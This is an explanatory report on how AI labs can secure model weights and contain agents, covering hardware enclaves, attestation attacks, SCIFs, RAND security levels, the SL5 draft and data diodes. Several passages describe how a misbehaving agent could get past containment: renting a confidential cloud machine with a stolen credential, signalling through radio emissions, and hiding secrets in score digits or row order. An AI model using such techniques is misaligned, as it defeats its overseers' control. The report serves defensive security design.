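Sandboxes and network rules leave a machine's administrators in control of everything on it. In the example cluster, an administrator of a serving machine can copy the model's weights from the machine's memory, because the processor needs them there in readable form. A *hardware enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, keeps even the operating system and the hypervisor out of its memory. Cloud customers use enclaves to run private work on someone else's computers.

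A dishonest cloud provider could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how enclaves use encryption to guard against spying and attestation to guard against program substitution.

### Memory encryption

The processor protects an enclave's memory with access rules and encryption, as Wilke explains in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck. The access rules stop other software on the machine from reading the memory, and the encryption is meant to protect it from someone with physical access to the memory hardware.

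1. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a new key that no software can read.
2. The processor encrypts the enclave's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.
3. Inside the processor, the data is readable, and the access rules protect it there.
4. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key.

Software inside the enclave has to encrypt anything it saves to disk.

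Encryption hides data but doesn't by itself reveal whether someone has altered it or replaced it with an old copy. Intel's early enclaves on personal computers checked for both, but could protect at most 512 megabytes. Server versions can protect up to a terabyte, which a large AI model needs, but they lack those checks. They also encrypt *deterministically*: the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer without the key can tell when a value recurs.

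### Measurement and attestation

Encrypted memory is little use to a customer if the program inside sends the data to someone else. The customer needs to know which software the enclave has loaded, and the machine establishes this through a *measured launch*. Each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common way to combine these hashes is

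Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(layerₙ)),

where *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two values and *Mₙ* is the measurement after *n* layers. Changing any layer changes every later measurement, so a modified kernel can't hide behind an unmodified application.

*Attestation* is a hardware-signed record of which software has been loaded. Suppose the example cluster's weight store holds only encrypted weights, and a separate key service holds the key. A serving machine running as an enclave requests that key.

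1. The key service sends the enclave a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The enclave made its own pair of keys when it started. It asks the processor for a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the public key of that pair.
3. The processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks the nonce, rejects firmware below a minimum version, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
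5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Including the public key in the report stops an attacker from using a genuine report from an approved machine to receive the weight key on another one.

A measurement is just a number, so the verifier has to know which software produces it. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the software and compare. The lowest layers of Intel's and AMD's processors are closed, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for those. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence is also only as good as the verifier's list of approved software. If the list still includes a version with a known flaw, that version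 will pass the check.

### Programs, machines and graphics processors

Enclave designs differ mainly in how much software they put inside.

| Design | What it encloses | Software the owner of the data must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | That part of the program |
| AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Its operating system and all the programs that handle the data |
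| Nvidia confidential computing | A GPU attached to a protected virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, plus the GPU's firmware |

SGX requires trusting the least software, but developers usually have to divide their program into protected and unprotected parts or add a layer that adapts it to the enclave. SEV-SNP and TDX run ordinary software with few changes, but they add a complete guest kernel to the trusted computing base.

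Protecting only the CPU isn't enough for a large model, because GPUs do most of the computation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. This cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as processing on a GPU.

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. It starts in a mode that blocks the host's access, and it encrypts traffic between itself and the protected virtual machine. Nvidia's newer B200 also encrypts the links between GPUs, which matters for models too big to fit on one GPU. When a GPU is used, the verifier has to check two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU, and make sure they come from the same machine.

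### An untrusted model inside an enclave

An enclave protects a workload from the machine's owner. When a laboratory tests an agent that might misbehave, the owner needs protection from the workload, which an enclave doesn't provide.

Suppose the operators move one of the cluster's agents into a TDX virtual machine and leave its network connections unchanged. The host can no longer read the agent's memory, but the agent can still send the same requests to the package mirror. The virtual machine helps keep the agent off the host, but an ordinary virtual machine would do that too. The agent needs the same sandbox and network rules as it would without memory encryption.

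Encryption can make containment harder, because security software on the host can't inspect an enclave's memory. Nvidia disables detailed profiling and some precise timers in confidential mode, since they might leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid (2026) had to turn on a debug mode to trace individual commands to the GPU for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The operators can still switch the enclave off and see its network traffic, though they can't read the traffic if the agent encrypts it.

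An agent with a stolen cloud credential could rent a confidential machine, and the cloud provider would not be able to read the machine's memory to find out what the agent was doing.

A laboratory that wants both kinds of protection can put the serving machines, which load the weights, in enclaves and run the agents' code in ordinary microVMs. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity would have to run inside those enclaves, as part of the approved software.

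Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain a highly capable model directly. They suggest that if the model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. The launch process they describe would not do this by itself, because it measures software only as it loads. A model that exploits a bug in a running program can change what the program does without reloading it. Stopping the machine would require a second program that keeps checking the first and that the model cannot tamper with.

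### Weights and sandbox images

Enclaves are more useful for controlling where a laboratory's valuable files and credentials can go. With the key exchange above, the weights are readable only on machines running approved software. A thief who copies the weight store, or an agent that finds a way to read it, gets an encrypted file. An administrator who installs a modified serving program doesn't get the key. But an agent that takes over the approved serving program can still read the weights from inside the enclave.

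A laboratory could make the same check before an experiment starts. The credential service would issue a run's tokens only after the sandbox machine proves that it has loaded the approved image, with its system-call filter and monitoring software. This would catch an altered image, or an old one that an operator started by mistake.

Attestation says nothing about flaws in the approved image, so OpenAI's package service would have passed such a check in July 2026.

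### Tests with secrets on both sides

Outside evaluators often need to keep their test questions secret from the company whose model they are testing. If the company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and later scores will mean less. The company, in turn, doesn't want to give the evaluators its model's weights. An enclave can hold both the questions and the weights, as long as each side can check beforehand what the software inside will do with its secret.

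OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software called PySyft for this kind of work, first tried the idea in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organization kept its asset on its own server and published a fake version with the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the fake versions. Both organizations reviewed and approved the code before the real assets were sent over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave, which used AMD's SEV-SNP and an H100, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

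This pilot used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest, about 96 percent of the time, agreeing on what to run.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced a test of Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100 and a TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, tested the model with MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

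Both sides may also want to hide their code, but neither can approve code it can't read. OpenMined's solution lets each side redact parts of its program. The enclave then verifies that the redacted parts call only functions on an allowlist, which includes ordinary mathematical operations but nothing that uses the network. Hidden code can therefore do secret calculations on the evaluator's data but can't send the data anywhere.

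The pilot showed that two organizations could run a test this way with assets they cared about. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents that as the milestone the 2024 pilot had missed. But the protection for the evaluators was weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests, for reasons that the 2026 technical report itself gives:

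- Gemini's software included proprietary functions that were too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or have the enclave check all of it against the allowlist. AVERI knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

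An enclave's guarantee normally holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the customer. Here Google was the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts, but it also owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as an ordinary logging system saving the prompts and a later training run picking them up. An evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would want a different company to host the enclave and check the attestation.

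Model size is another limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argued that confidential evaluations needed significant efficiency improvements before they would suit frontier models. The later pilot ran on a single GPU, and its designers say their next step is evaluations across many machines. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

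### What the protection costs

The measured slowdown for AI work ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared two models with and without protection on one H100. Asad and Grunseid did the same on one to eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but their comparisons used the same machine and changed only the protection.

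| Workload | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B answering requests | 1 H100 | 15% fewer tokens per second, 22% longer wait for the first one |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B answering requests | 1 H100 | 17% fewer tokens per second, 28% longer wait for the first one |
| Answering requests, standard software | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| Answering requests, tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Large model answering requests, tuned | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
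| Large model answering requests, tuned | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

The table gives the throughput gaps as percentages of the normal speed. Wang and colleagues report them as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed instead.

Protection barely slows the GPU's calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt each command it sends to the GPU. A command that normally takes 3.45 microseconds takes 15.7 with protection. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 commands. Protection raised the time for a step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they bundled all the commands together, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. This explains why tuning matters so much, and why a laboratory that turns protection on without tuning may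 conclude that it's too slow to use.

Tuning helps less with training, because the GPUs keep exchanging results over encrypted links. The 10 to 13 percent figure also comes from a single machine. A frontier training run uses many machines, and the traffic between them would have to be encrypted and measured separately.

Protection also slows the loading of weights. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found 45 to 70 percent higher throughput without protection when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of an H100. By contrast, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no slowdown for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model it tested on the H100. A cluster that serves one model for days at a time should therefore lose far less throughput than one that tests a new checkpoint every few minutes.

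### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on server enclaves. Each attack used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. All three required physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Type of memory | Main guarantee broken |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Nobody outside can read or change SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX memory and attestation keys stay secret |
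| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in current servers | SGX and TDX attestation is genuine; secrets in SEV-SNP machines stay secret |

The encrypted connection to memory was the boundary that failed. Many users had assumed that tapping it required a specialist laboratory, and earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes doing it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM device cost $50.

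The loss of attestation did more damage than the loss of secrecy on any one machine. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report saying that approved software is running in an enclave when there is no enclave. In the exchange described earlier, every check would pass and the key service would send the attacker the weight key. Nvidia's protection failed along with Intel's, because the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI programs without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

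Intel and AMD replied that they had never claimed their products would withstand such attacks. Intel said its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, and it declined to list Battering RAM and WireTap as vulnerabilities. It added that an optional integrity check on newer Xeon processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. After the third attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix. AMD does sometimes respond to attacks that its stated guarantee doesn't cover. In December 2025 it released firmware to counter a different physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too.

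The replies fairly describe what the companies had guaranteed. They are less reassuring to a customer who bought an enclave to avoid having to trust the machine's operator, because the operator has physical access to the machine.

### Changes in 2026

No update can repair the encryption in processors already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine in current chips through microcode, the low-level software it can update after sale. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but this didn't stop the TEE.fail attack, which reads the memory connection directly.

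Researchers have since found more weaknesses. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack, published in September, that uses a device costing less than $200. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief access to the hardware. The attack works because server enclaves rely on data read back from memory being current but no longer check that it is.

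A 2026 attack called Fabricked is more worrying for cloud customers because it needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP machines and forge their attestation reports. During startup, the host misconfigures the part of the processor that directs memory traffic, which AMD's design wrongly assumed a host could not do. AMD can't dismiss Fabricked as a physical attack, since SEV-SNP exists to stop malicious hosts. A host may also learn something from the timing and pattern of an enclave's memory use, which AMD's *TDXRay* treats as outside its guarantee.

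Some customers have responded by checking where a machine is as well as what it runs. Their verifiers accept reports only from machines in known data centers, or only from individual processors on a list. Intel also advises customers to find out how well a machine is physically protected before they trust it. A laboratory that owns its servers can easily keep a list of approved processors, because it can record each one before installing it. The key service would then refuse a report signed by any other chip, but it would still accept one signed with a key stolen from a listed chip, so the laboratory also has to control who can open the servers.

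## What is a SCIF, and can AI research be done inside one?

A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building where US intelligence agencies handle compartmented intelligence. The current rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2010. The directive requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss compartmented intelligence only in an accredited SCIF. A laboratory that wants to control who can open its servers can borrow from these rules.

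### Walls, sound and radio signals

The directive comes with detailed construction rules. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) summarize the main ones in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* because they want AI laboratories to adopt many of them.

A SCIF's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure, so an intruder can't climb through the space above a false ceiling. Pipes, ducts and cables have to pass through without leaving a gap. The walls also have to block speech. At the level called Sound Group 3, someone outside may notice loud talking but can't make out the words. Sound Group 4 is stricter and suits rooms with loudspeakers or video calls.

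Computers give off faint radio signals as they work, and an eavesdropper with a good receiver can sometimes use these signals to reconstruct data. The government calls both this problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. The measures include metal shielding in the walls and filters on the power supply, because changes in a computer's power use can also reveal what it is doing. For an ordinary SCIF, a government specialist decides how much of this protection it needs.

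Locks and electronic checks control the doors, and motion sensors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave secret material out when they go home, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers. A room full of running servers would probably need the faster response, because the servers would not be locked away every night. People leave phones, smart watches and other personal devices with radios or microphones outside.

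An agency's Accrediting Official must approve the finished room before anyone uses it for compartmented intelligence. Inspectors return periodically, and the agency can withdraw the accreditation. If a room can't meet one of the rules, the Accrediting Official must explain in writing exactly how it departs from the rule and why that is necessary, and a different official decides whether to grant a waiver. Other agencies can normally use a SCIF that has no waivers, so they don't each have to build their own.

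The 2010 directive let existing SCIFs continue under older rules until their next accreditation, so an accredited room did not always meet the current rules. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705.

### Clearances, compartments and need to know

A *clearance* is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Access to compartmented intelligence has its own eligibility standards, which ODNI set out in a separate directive, ICD 704.

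A top secret clearance doesn't entitle someone to read everything that is top secret. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into *compartments*, each with its own list of approved people. According to a presentation by SAME (2024), a society of American military engineers, this material falls into two main categories, compartmented intelligence and special access programs, and both need rooms built to the ICD 705 standards. Even people approved for a compartment need a work-related reason to open a particular file in it, a requirement known as *need to know*.

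Software can enforce the first two conditions with the labels Sandhu described, which combine a level with a set of compartments. Need to know is harder to automate because it depends on what someone is currently working on.

AI companies could apply the same approach to their research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the research nonprofit RAND, proposes compartments as the main way to protect discoveries about how to build models. It recommends limiting the number of places that hold a complete discovery, so that one theft or one disloyal employee reveals only part of it. Discoveries need this protection more than weights do because an engineer can't memorize terabytes of weights but can easily remember a model's design. Walls and device bans can't stop the engineer from taking that knowledge home.

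### A program inside the room

Moving the whole example cluster into a SCIF without changing its software or connections would help with some threats but not others.

| Threat | Does the SCIF help? |
|---|---|
| A thief carries off a disk | Yes, through guards, locks and alarms |
| Someone attaches a device to a server's memory, as in the TEE.fail attack | Yes, unless a trusted person does it |
| A listener outside picks up a server's radio signals | Yes, if the room has enough shielding |
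| An agent gets out through the package mirror's internet connection | No |
| One run leaves notes for another | No |
| An agent deletes another team's results | No |

SCIF rules are meant to stop information from leaving through people, objects, sound or radio signals. Other rules govern the computers and networks inside, which agencies approve separately. Many SCIFs contain computers connected to unclassified networks, so a SCIF doesn't guarantee an *air gap*, the absence of a network connection to the outside.

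Guards at the door also can't screen an AI agent, because an employee starts it on a machine that is already inside. The agent needs no clearance and acts with whatever permissions that employee gave it. The nearest equivalent to need-to-know is least privilege, which the operators have to enforce in software.

The shielding does restrict a program in one way, by weakening any radio signals it could use to communicate. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might send a message by varying a machine's radio emissions. They recommend putting the most sensitive servers in shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

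### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave laboratories and governments a common scale for discussing this kind of protection. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
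| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, on a top-priority target | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

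The last attacker would also have access and equipment that its government had built up over decades, and knowledge years ahead of anything public.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts to estimate which attackers could use each one. The scores are rough averages of their estimates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The scores are a reasonable basis for planning, but they don't measure how often real defenses stop attacks.

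The levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left out sabotage of a model and misuse through legitimate access. The levels measure protection against inward harm, as defined earlier. A laboratory could reach SL5 for its weight store and still run an agent that damages someone else's systems over a permitted connection.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the group, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practices fall short of that level. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and special chips. A laboratory that prepared them early could then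 switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft describes an air-gapped network that can extend across several sites, including research offices. Every computer on it must be in a *Red Zone*, a space built to rules taken from ICD 705. Encrypted links connect the sites, and each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this would keep out the strongest states over long distances. An air gap doesn't rule out intrusion either. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among possible attacks.

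Within this network, *Weight Enclaves* hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Each is an isolated network at a single site, although the draft also requires its AI processors to have many of the features of a hardware enclave. A Weight Enclave runs only software that has passed testing and is validly signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it.

In the example cluster, the serving machines and the weight store would be in a Weight Enclave. The thousand sandboxes would be outside it but still on the air-gapped network. The draft lets agents run code there that no person has fully reviewed, as long as the code runs in a confined environment with few privileges.

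A hardware device limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave per second. The limit works even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside, because the weights are so much larger than the text that normally leaves. The draft doesn't set a figure, but the cluster can serve as an example. Suppose each agent receives an average of 200 bytes of text per second from the model. A thousand agents then need 200,000 bytes per second, and sending one terabyte of weights at that rate would take

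10¹² ÷ 200,000 = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days.

A thief using the full rate would leave nothing for the agents, so the operators would soon notice. A thief using a tenth of it might escape notice but would need about 19 months. The draft suggests several ways to lower the limit further, such as removing the model's private reasoning before its replies leave, or having the model send out only a plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

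The same limit makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry encrypted drives between sites once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

Some of the hardware the draft calls for doesn't exist yet. The draft requires AI processors that resist physical tampering and that can block the host computer from accessing their memory without relying on the host's processor. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which include the B200, meet neither requirement.

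At least two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and only people with the highest of five company-issued clearances may enter without an escort. Companies can't issue government clearances, so under the draft they collect similar background information from sources that private employers can lawfully use. The draft makes a company's own security chief responsible for accrediting its rooms, whereas under ICD 705 the Accrediting Official can't approve a waiver for a room that breaks the rules. The draft also leaves open whether a company's approval of its own building provides much assurance.

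*AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes the firmer position that only the government has the powers and capabilities needed for SL5. It adds that companies have little incentive to pay for the last layers of protection, which become steadily more expensive while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. The argument about government powers is strongest for vetting, since an employer can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign spy agency, and weaker for walls and encryption devices, which a company can buy.

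This version of the draft also contains no measures specifically for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, though Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a type of insider threat. They expect defenses against foreign states to provide much of the same protection. The bandwidth limit does, since it works the same way whoever is sending the weights. However, the draft has little on how to keep experiments outside the Weight Enclave from interfering with one another, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 through a shared package service.

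Laboratories have not settled on SL5 as their goal. The program for a NIST workshop in July 2026 listed a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a less demanding RAND standard for SL3.

### RAND's inference data center

*Inference* means running a finished model to answer questions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that only run inference and do so at SL5. In 2024, RAND assumed that most frontier models must be available online at any time, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. The new design is for customers who can give up some of that availability.

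The design divides the system strictly into partitions, which RAND calls realms. Data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only, restrict the traffic. The messages that cross between realms follow formally verified protocols. A building with these parts might handle a question like this:

1. The question enters through a diode that can't carry anything back out.
2. A small partition checks that the message has exactly the permitted format and length. It discards anything else.
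3. The partition that holds the weights receives the question and computes an answer.
4. Another partition checks the format and length of the answer and sends it out through a second diode.

The arrangement resembles Rushby's separation kernel on the scale of a building. An attacker's malicious question has to get past a very simple checker before reaching the model's complicated software. Even if the question compromises the machine, the attacker can't exchange messages with it over the incoming line.

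A protocol is the set of rules for what each side may send and when. A formal proof about a protocol covers every possible message, as the seL4 proofs cover every system call. A proof might establish that the system will send only answers of the permitted length, whatever sequence of questions it receives, but the wording of those answers could still contain hidden information.

RAND applies the same approach to everything from the overall concept down to the circuits. The engineers build only the features the task requires and use formal methods on the most critical parts. Leaving out a feature also removes its flaws, so if a building doesn't offer remote maintenance, for example, the engineers don't have to secure it.

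Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses an owner most wants to prevent, then repeatedly removed steps and features the data center could do without.

| Question | Their decision |
|---|---|
| When must it be available? | Intermittently, for users who can tolerate delays |
| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software and no networking |
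| What kind of equipment does it use? | Custom equipment for one purpose |
| What may people bring in? | A restricted set of physical supplies |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible |

They compare the result to a factory, which takes in known materials and makes one product. They also conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefits. The example cluster supports that view, because its most dangerous connection belongs to a package mirror included mainly for convenience.

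RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. It recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It says builders could start today with proven technology, but the next step it proposes is detailed design and prototypes. The case for the design's security rests on the design alone until someone builds one and skilled attackers test it.

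### Why research is harder to house

An inference center can use the same software for months, and a proof about that software stays valid until engineers change it. Researchers don't yet know what works, so a team may change its code several times a day to try different ideas. Verifying a change can take far longer than making it, as the seL4 team found.

Code review takes less work than proof but is still too slow to apply to every change. If 100 researchers each make one change a day and each review takes an hour, the laboratory needs more than 12 full-time reviewers. If each of the cluster's thousand agents also writes ten programs a day, reviewing those would take another 10,000 hours a day. The SL5 draft therefore relies on confinement for code that doesn't touch the weights directly.

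Some research does need the weights. RAND pointed out in 2024 that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to them, so a laboratory can put them behind an interface that returns only answers. But researchers who study how a model works internally may need to read any part of it and change their measurements after each result. Under the SL5 draft, they would need to get each new tool tested and signed before using it inside the Weight Enclave. An agent investigating a model's strange answers, as in the earlier example, could not write a short program and run it on the weights a minute later.

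Research also brings in far more outside material than inference does. An inference center might accept only short questions in a fixed format, while a training project needs large datasets and new software packages. The SL5 draft would hold this material in a separate area until automated tools had screened it and people had reviewed whatever the tools flagged. This would delay the work and still leave some of the risk. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current tools can't reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has prepared to corrupt a model.

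Research output is also more varied than a model's answers, whose size and format an operator can predict. A research project may produce graphs, code, error messages or a complete new model, and someone has to decide what can leave the facility.

A SCIF works best when few people need to enter and each has a narrow job. But someone investigating a failed training run may need to know about the data, the model's design and the software that connects the processors. If those are separate compartments, the laboratory has to admit that person to all three or accept a slower investigation. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the SL5 draft does not yet specify how companies should vet them. RAND's work on research discoveries also warns that its two highest levels involve major organizational sacrifices and may require isolated facilities and intensive vetting.

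AI processors need so much power and cooling that thick cables and large pipes or ducts have to cross a perimeter that is supposed to have no gaps. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire protection systems that several Red Zones share.

Research in a SCIF is still possible. Weapons laboratories have written and run experimental programs on classified computers for decades. It would be more practical for an AI company to do most early experiments on small models outside, then take only the chosen code and data inside for the few runs that produce a dangerous model. The company would still need a sandbox inside the room, because a model that behaved well at a small scale may not behave well at a large one.

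### Frontier models on classified networks

Governments already run frontier models in classified environments. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. The model could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said agencies were already using them in classified settings.

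In all three cases, a company trained the model elsewhere and the government ran it. These deployments are good evidence that a large model can work without an internet connection, but much weaker evidence that AI research can be done that way, because the users didn't need to alter the model or install new software every day.

In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment because both their questions and their judgments of the answers could be classified. They were studying how a finished model behaved, so they didn't need to change code constantly, as training researchers do.

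Anthropic later reported that the agency turned what the specialists had learned into a list of warning signs, at a classification level low enough to share with the company's engineers. Anthropic used the list to make artificial examples and built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The secret knowledge stayed with the government, and most of the engineering took place outside. This worked because the specialists could reduce their findings to a short list that was safe to share. It is much harder to do that with a trained model or a large body of experimental results.

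## How do results leave an isolated system, and what can leak with them?

An experiment is useless if nobody learns its result, so the boundary around an isolated system needs at least one opening. Staff carry reports out of a secure facility, and the example cluster sends scores and logs to its operators. Even OpenAI's offline training system has some outside connections. An agent can try to send other information out the same way, such as a password hidden in a table of scores.

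### Diodes, guards, reviewers and volume limits

A *data diode*, the one-way device in RAND's inference data center, typically has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back through the fiber, even if an attacker controls all its software.

An ordinary network connection sends a little information out even when people use it only to bring data in, because the receiving computer acknowledges each message. A program on that computer could leak data by delaying some acknowledgments, with a quick one standing for 0 and a slow one for 1. A data diode prevents this by carrying no acknowledgments, so the sender never learns whether a file arrived intact and has to send extra copies or error-correcting data.

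A diode's direction determines what it protects. If it points into the cluster, operators can send packages in, but the weights can't leave through it. If it points out, results can leave and outsiders can't send commands through it, but the weights can leave as easily as a score. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions form a two-way connection, which is why RAND's design also needs format checkers.

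A *cross-domain guard* inspects everything passing between two networks with different security rules. For a table of the thousand runs' scores, it might check that there are exactly 1,000 rows, each with a run number and a score from 0 to 100, and reject anything else. Some products combine a guard with a diode. OPSWAT, for example, advertises one that scans each file for malware and sanitizes it before sending it across.

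A table that passes every check can still hide a message. Suppose an agent compiles a table of 1,000 rows, with one score per row, and gives each score to four decimal places, though nobody needs the last two digits. The agent can choose those digits freely and so hide log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in each score. That adds up to about 6,600 bits in the whole table, enough for 25 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The order of the rows could carry even more, since log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,500 bits.

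A careful guard would round the scores to whole numbers and sort the rows itself. The agent could then hide data only by reporting false scores, which the operators can prevent by calculating the scores with software outside the sandbox.

Human reviewers can judge things that a guard can't, such as whether a graph answers the question the experiment asked or whether there is any reason to release a file, but they can't see a message hidden in the choice of words or the exact color of a few pixels. They are also slow. At 250 words a minute, reading one 2,000-word report from each of the thousand runs would take about 133 hours.

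A limit on outgoing volume, like the one in the SL5 draft, applies regardless of content, so a sender can't exceed it by encrypting or hiding data.

| Control | What it can enforce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Data moves in one direction | Anything about the content |
| Guard | Format, length and permitted values | Messages hidden in permitted values |
| Release review | The content makes sense and has a reason to leave | Hidden messages, and anything the reviewer misunderstands |
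| Volume limit | The total amount sent through this opening | Secrets small enough to fit within the limit |

### The confinement problem

All four controls apply to openings that the designers know about. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) showed that a program can send messages through parts of a computer that nobody designed for communication. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, so access rules can't withhold it, but the program may secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing this leak is the *confinement problem*. An agent that has to read a model's weights poses the same problem.

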